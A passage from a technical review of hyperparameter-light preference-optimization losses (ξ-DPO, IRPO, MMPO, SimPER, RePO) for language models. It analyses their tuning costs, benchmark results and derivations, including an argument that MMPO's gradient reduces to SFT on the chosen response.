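The columns have different scales, so values should be compared only within a column. RePO no longer trains on any of the three pairs. SimPER trains most strongly on the first pair, whose responses are already probable, and very little on the third. ξ-DPO no longer trains on the first pair but still trains on the other two. With β removed, each loss's formula still determines which pairs count most, but the developer can no longer change that weighting.

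### A quantile in place of a search

A developer sets ξ by running the initial model over the preference data once, calculating $m$ for every pair, and taking a high quantile of the results. This requires no trial training runs. Fan and colleagues use the 95th percentile for low-gap data and the 99.9th for high-gap data. With these values, ξ-DPO scored 1.9 to 3.3 points higher than the published SimPO results on all four models they tested.

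They then varied the quantile. SimPO scored 55.6% on the Llama 3 data below and 30.2% on the Mistral data.

| Data | Quantile | ξ | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, classed as low-gap | 90% | 0.25 | 56.4% |
| | 95% | 0.35 | 57.5% |
| | 99.9% | between 0.64 and 0.92 | 19.2% |
| Mistral, classed as high-gap | 95% | 0.23 | 29.3% |
| | 97% | between 0.23 and 0.41 | 32.4% |
| | 99.9% | 0.45 | 33.2% |

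Fan and colleagues call the method robust because scores move by only about a point within the narrower ranges, 90–95% and 97–99.9%. But the rule assigns either 95% or 99.9%, so a developer's most likely mistake is to put a dataset in the wrong class. This mistake lowers Llama 3's score by 38 points and makes its text repetitive. It lowers Mistral's score by 4 points, which puts it slightly below SimPO.

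Choosing the class can be difficult. The paper's rule depends on how the data was made. A strong reward model can separate answers of similar quality and so produces low-gap data, while a weaker one produces high-gap data. The class can't be identified from the initial gaps, which are nearly identical on the low-gap and high-gap Llama 3 datasets, even though the rule sets ξ to 0.35 for one and 0.90 for the other. The rule also doesn't cover human labels or pairs from several sources.

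A ξ of 0.90 is also an extreme target. A pair reaches its target when

$$\frac{a_l}{a_w} = \frac{1+\xi}{1-\xi}$$

When ξ is 0.35, the required ratio is 2.1, so a chosen response at −1.0 needs a rejected one at −2.1. When ξ is 0.90, the required ratio is 19, which almost no pair will reach, so the filter meant to drop finished pairs drops almost none. The model still scored 47.1% on the high-gap data with this setting. On the low-gap data, with the same starting model and learning rate and a ξ that may have been similar, the score was 19.2%. The difference must come from the labels, the responses or instability between runs, none of which the quantile rule measures.

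A test outside chat used Text-to-SQL, where a model turns a question into a database query and a program can check the answer. The rule gave a ξ of 0.26. ξ-DPO reached 69.0% accuracy, up from 51.0% before preference training, which suggests the rule can work on another task. But SimPO reached 68.7% with its original settings, so SimPO again lost almost no accuracy by skipping the search.

### IRPO learns the margin from a classifier

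IRPO (Implicit policy Regularized Preference Optimization) has one setting, β, like DPO. It aims to provide the benefit of SimPO's margin without making anyone tune γ. (Pang and colleagues' Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization has the same initials but is a different method.)

DPO takes its margin for each pair from the reference model. Jang and colleagues think this is a poor anchor if the reference model writes worse answers than the chosen ones. They imagine a winning policy $\pi_w$ that wrote all the chosen responses and a losing policy $\pi_l$ that wrote all the rejected ones. They penalise divergence from the winning policy instead of the reference model, and lower the reward for responses that the losing policy would often write. The steps of the DPO derivation then lead to

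$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big] - \beta\big[\ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l)\big]\Big), \qquad \ell(y) = \log\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}$$

Neither of these policies is available, but a classifier trained to tell chosen responses from rejected ones can estimate their ratio. Its ideal output is $d = \pi_w/(\pi_w + \pi_l)$, so $\ell = \log\frac{d}{1-d}$. Suppose the classifier outputs 0.8 for the chosen response in a pair and 0.3 for the rejected one. Then $\ell$ is 1.39 for the chosen response and −0.85 for the rejected one, and the pair's required gap in total log-probability is their difference, about 2.2.

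Training the classifier adds time to each IRPO run. On 16 A100 GPUs, one run took 3.7 hours, compared with 2.0 for DPO and 1.5 for SimPO. IRPO still took less time to tune than SimPO, but nearly twice as long as DPO. With a single learning rate, searching three values of β took 11 hours for IRPO and 6 for DPO, while searching 18 combinations of β and γ took 27 hours for SimPO. The classifier also has a learning rate and a size, which Jang and colleagues set without a search.

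The paper's largest reported gain over DPO, 15.4 points, is in raw win rate, and the IRPO model's answers were about twice as long as DPO's. After correction for length, the lead is 2.7 points. A length-normalised version produced shorter answers and beat DPO on length-controlled win rate for all four models, by 2.3 to 5.7 points. SimPO beat this version on three of the four. On Arena-Hard, the length-normalised version had a lower raw win rate than DPO for both Llama models, but after correction for length it was slightly ahead for one of them.

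The learned margin may have very little effect in the length-normalised version of IRPO, which looks more like SimPO with almost no margin than SimPO with a learned one. The published formula also divides the classifier's terms by the number of tokens, so for 200-token responses the required gap in the example shrinks from 2.2 to 0.011 per token. Meng and colleagues' settings for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 model required a gap of 0.56. Even if the classifier were 99.99% confident about both responses, the required gap would be only 0.09.

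### Why MMPO barely reacts to β

MMPO doesn't remove β but is supposed to make it matter less. Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, give each response a score

$$s = \log\pi_\theta(y \mid x) + R(y)$$

where $R$ combines β times the reference model's log-probability with a fixed bonus, rescaled to lie roughly between 0 and 1 across the batch. The bonus is a tunable number for chosen responses and 0.1 for rejected ones, so MMPO has more numbers than DPO. Its loss has two parts:

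$$-\log\big(e^{s_w} + e^{s_l}\big) \;-\; \log\sigma(s_w - s_l)$$

The first part makes both responses more probable, especially the one with the higher score. The second resembles DPO and widens the difference between the scores.

Najafi and Fyshe trained four models of 135 million to 8 billion parameters for five epochs at β values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.5. DPO's results varied much more with β than MMPO's, which hardly changed. At a β of 0.01, DPO's win rate on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 44.7% to 11.8% as training went on. Najafi and Fyshe attribute MMPO's stability mainly to the rescaling within each batch.

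The formula suggests a simpler reason. Since $\sigma(s_w - s_l) = e^{s_w}/(e^{s_w} + e^{s_l})$, the sum in the first part cancels against the denominator in the second:

$$-\log\big(e^{s_w} + e^{s_l}\big) - s_w + \log\big(e^{s_w} + e^{s_l}\big) = -s_w = -\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - R(y_w)$$

$R$ doesn't depend on the policy's weights, so the gradient is exactly that of SFT on the chosen response and depends on neither the rejected response nor β. The code printed in the paper adds the same two parts with equal weight, so models trained with it at different values of β can differ only by noise between runs.

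Switching off the rescaling changed the scores slightly, although by this calculation it shouldn't affect training. Either the change was noise or the experiments used code that differs from the printed version.

If Najafi and Fyshe ran the code as printed, their paper compares DPO against extra SFT. MMPO's best win rate was far higher than DPO's for the models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, but DPO's was higher for the other two, by 4.3 points at 360 million and 1.2 at 8 billion. Small models may gain more from imitating good answers than from comparing answers. Najafi and Fyshe also found that DPO beat SimPO in every experiment, contrary to most of the results above. They note that most of their models were small, and that they trained only low-rank adapters for the largest one.

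### What "hyperparameter-free" leaves out

The SimPER loss is hyperparameter-free, as Xiao and colleagues describe it, but training with it still requires choosing a learning rate. Their appendix lists the four learning rates they searched for SimPER and every other method. The next table gives the number of runs in a full grid over the values listed in the papers, assuming four learning rates for each loss.

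| Loss | Settings in the loss | Combinations listed | Runs with four learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPER | none | 1 | 4 |
| ξ-DPO | quantile | 2 | 8 |
| DPO | β | 3 | 12 |
| IRPO | β | 3 | 12 |
| RePO | γ′ | 4 | 16 |
| SimPO | β, γ | 12 to 24 | 48 to 96 |

Mahadik and colleagues needed 28 GPU-hours per setting for an 8-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback. At that rate, SimPER's four runs would take about 112 GPU-hours, compared with about 1,340 for a 48-run SimPO grid. ξ-DPO also needs only four runs if the developer already knows which quantile to use. Fan and colleagues avoided even those runs by taking their learning rates from AlphaDPO, but those rates came from an earlier search, and a new model would need another.

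A setting that disappears from the loss may also survive as a constant. SimPER belongs to a family of losses with a scale τ:

$$-e^{\tau a_w} + e^{\tau a_l}$$

SimPER fixes τ at 1. A larger τ concentrates training on responses that are already probable, while a τ close to zero weights all responses almost equally. A response with an average log-probability of −1.0 per token gets about 7 times the weight of one at −3.0 when τ is 1, and about 55 times when τ is 2.

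One of the original ablations tests another value of τ, because removing length normalisation is the same as setting τ to the number of tokens in the response. For the SFT-only Llama 3 model, this lowered the GSM8K score from 51.0% to 44.3% and the score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, from 62.6% to 46.9%. So τ matters, at least at the extremes, and the best value for a given model might be 0.5 or 2. RePO similarly fixes β at infinity.

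A fixed constant is still worth using if it comes close to the best value on every model and dataset. Testing this requires comparing losses with equal tuning compute, for instance by trying the same four learning rates for SimPER, RePO with γ′ fixed at 0.5, and DPO with β fixed at 0.01. Jang and colleagues instead say that they tuned each rival method thoroughly, without trying to equalise compute. Their results are still discouraging for SimPER, because DPO beat it on all four models with a grid only three times as large.

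Developers can also keep DPO and fix β in advance, as Olmo 3's developers did. This takes no more runs to tune the loss settings than SimPER does. None of the recipes for released models discussed earlier uses SimPER, RePO, ξ-DPO, IRPO or MMPO, but there are too few of these recipes to show how widely developers have adopted the losses.
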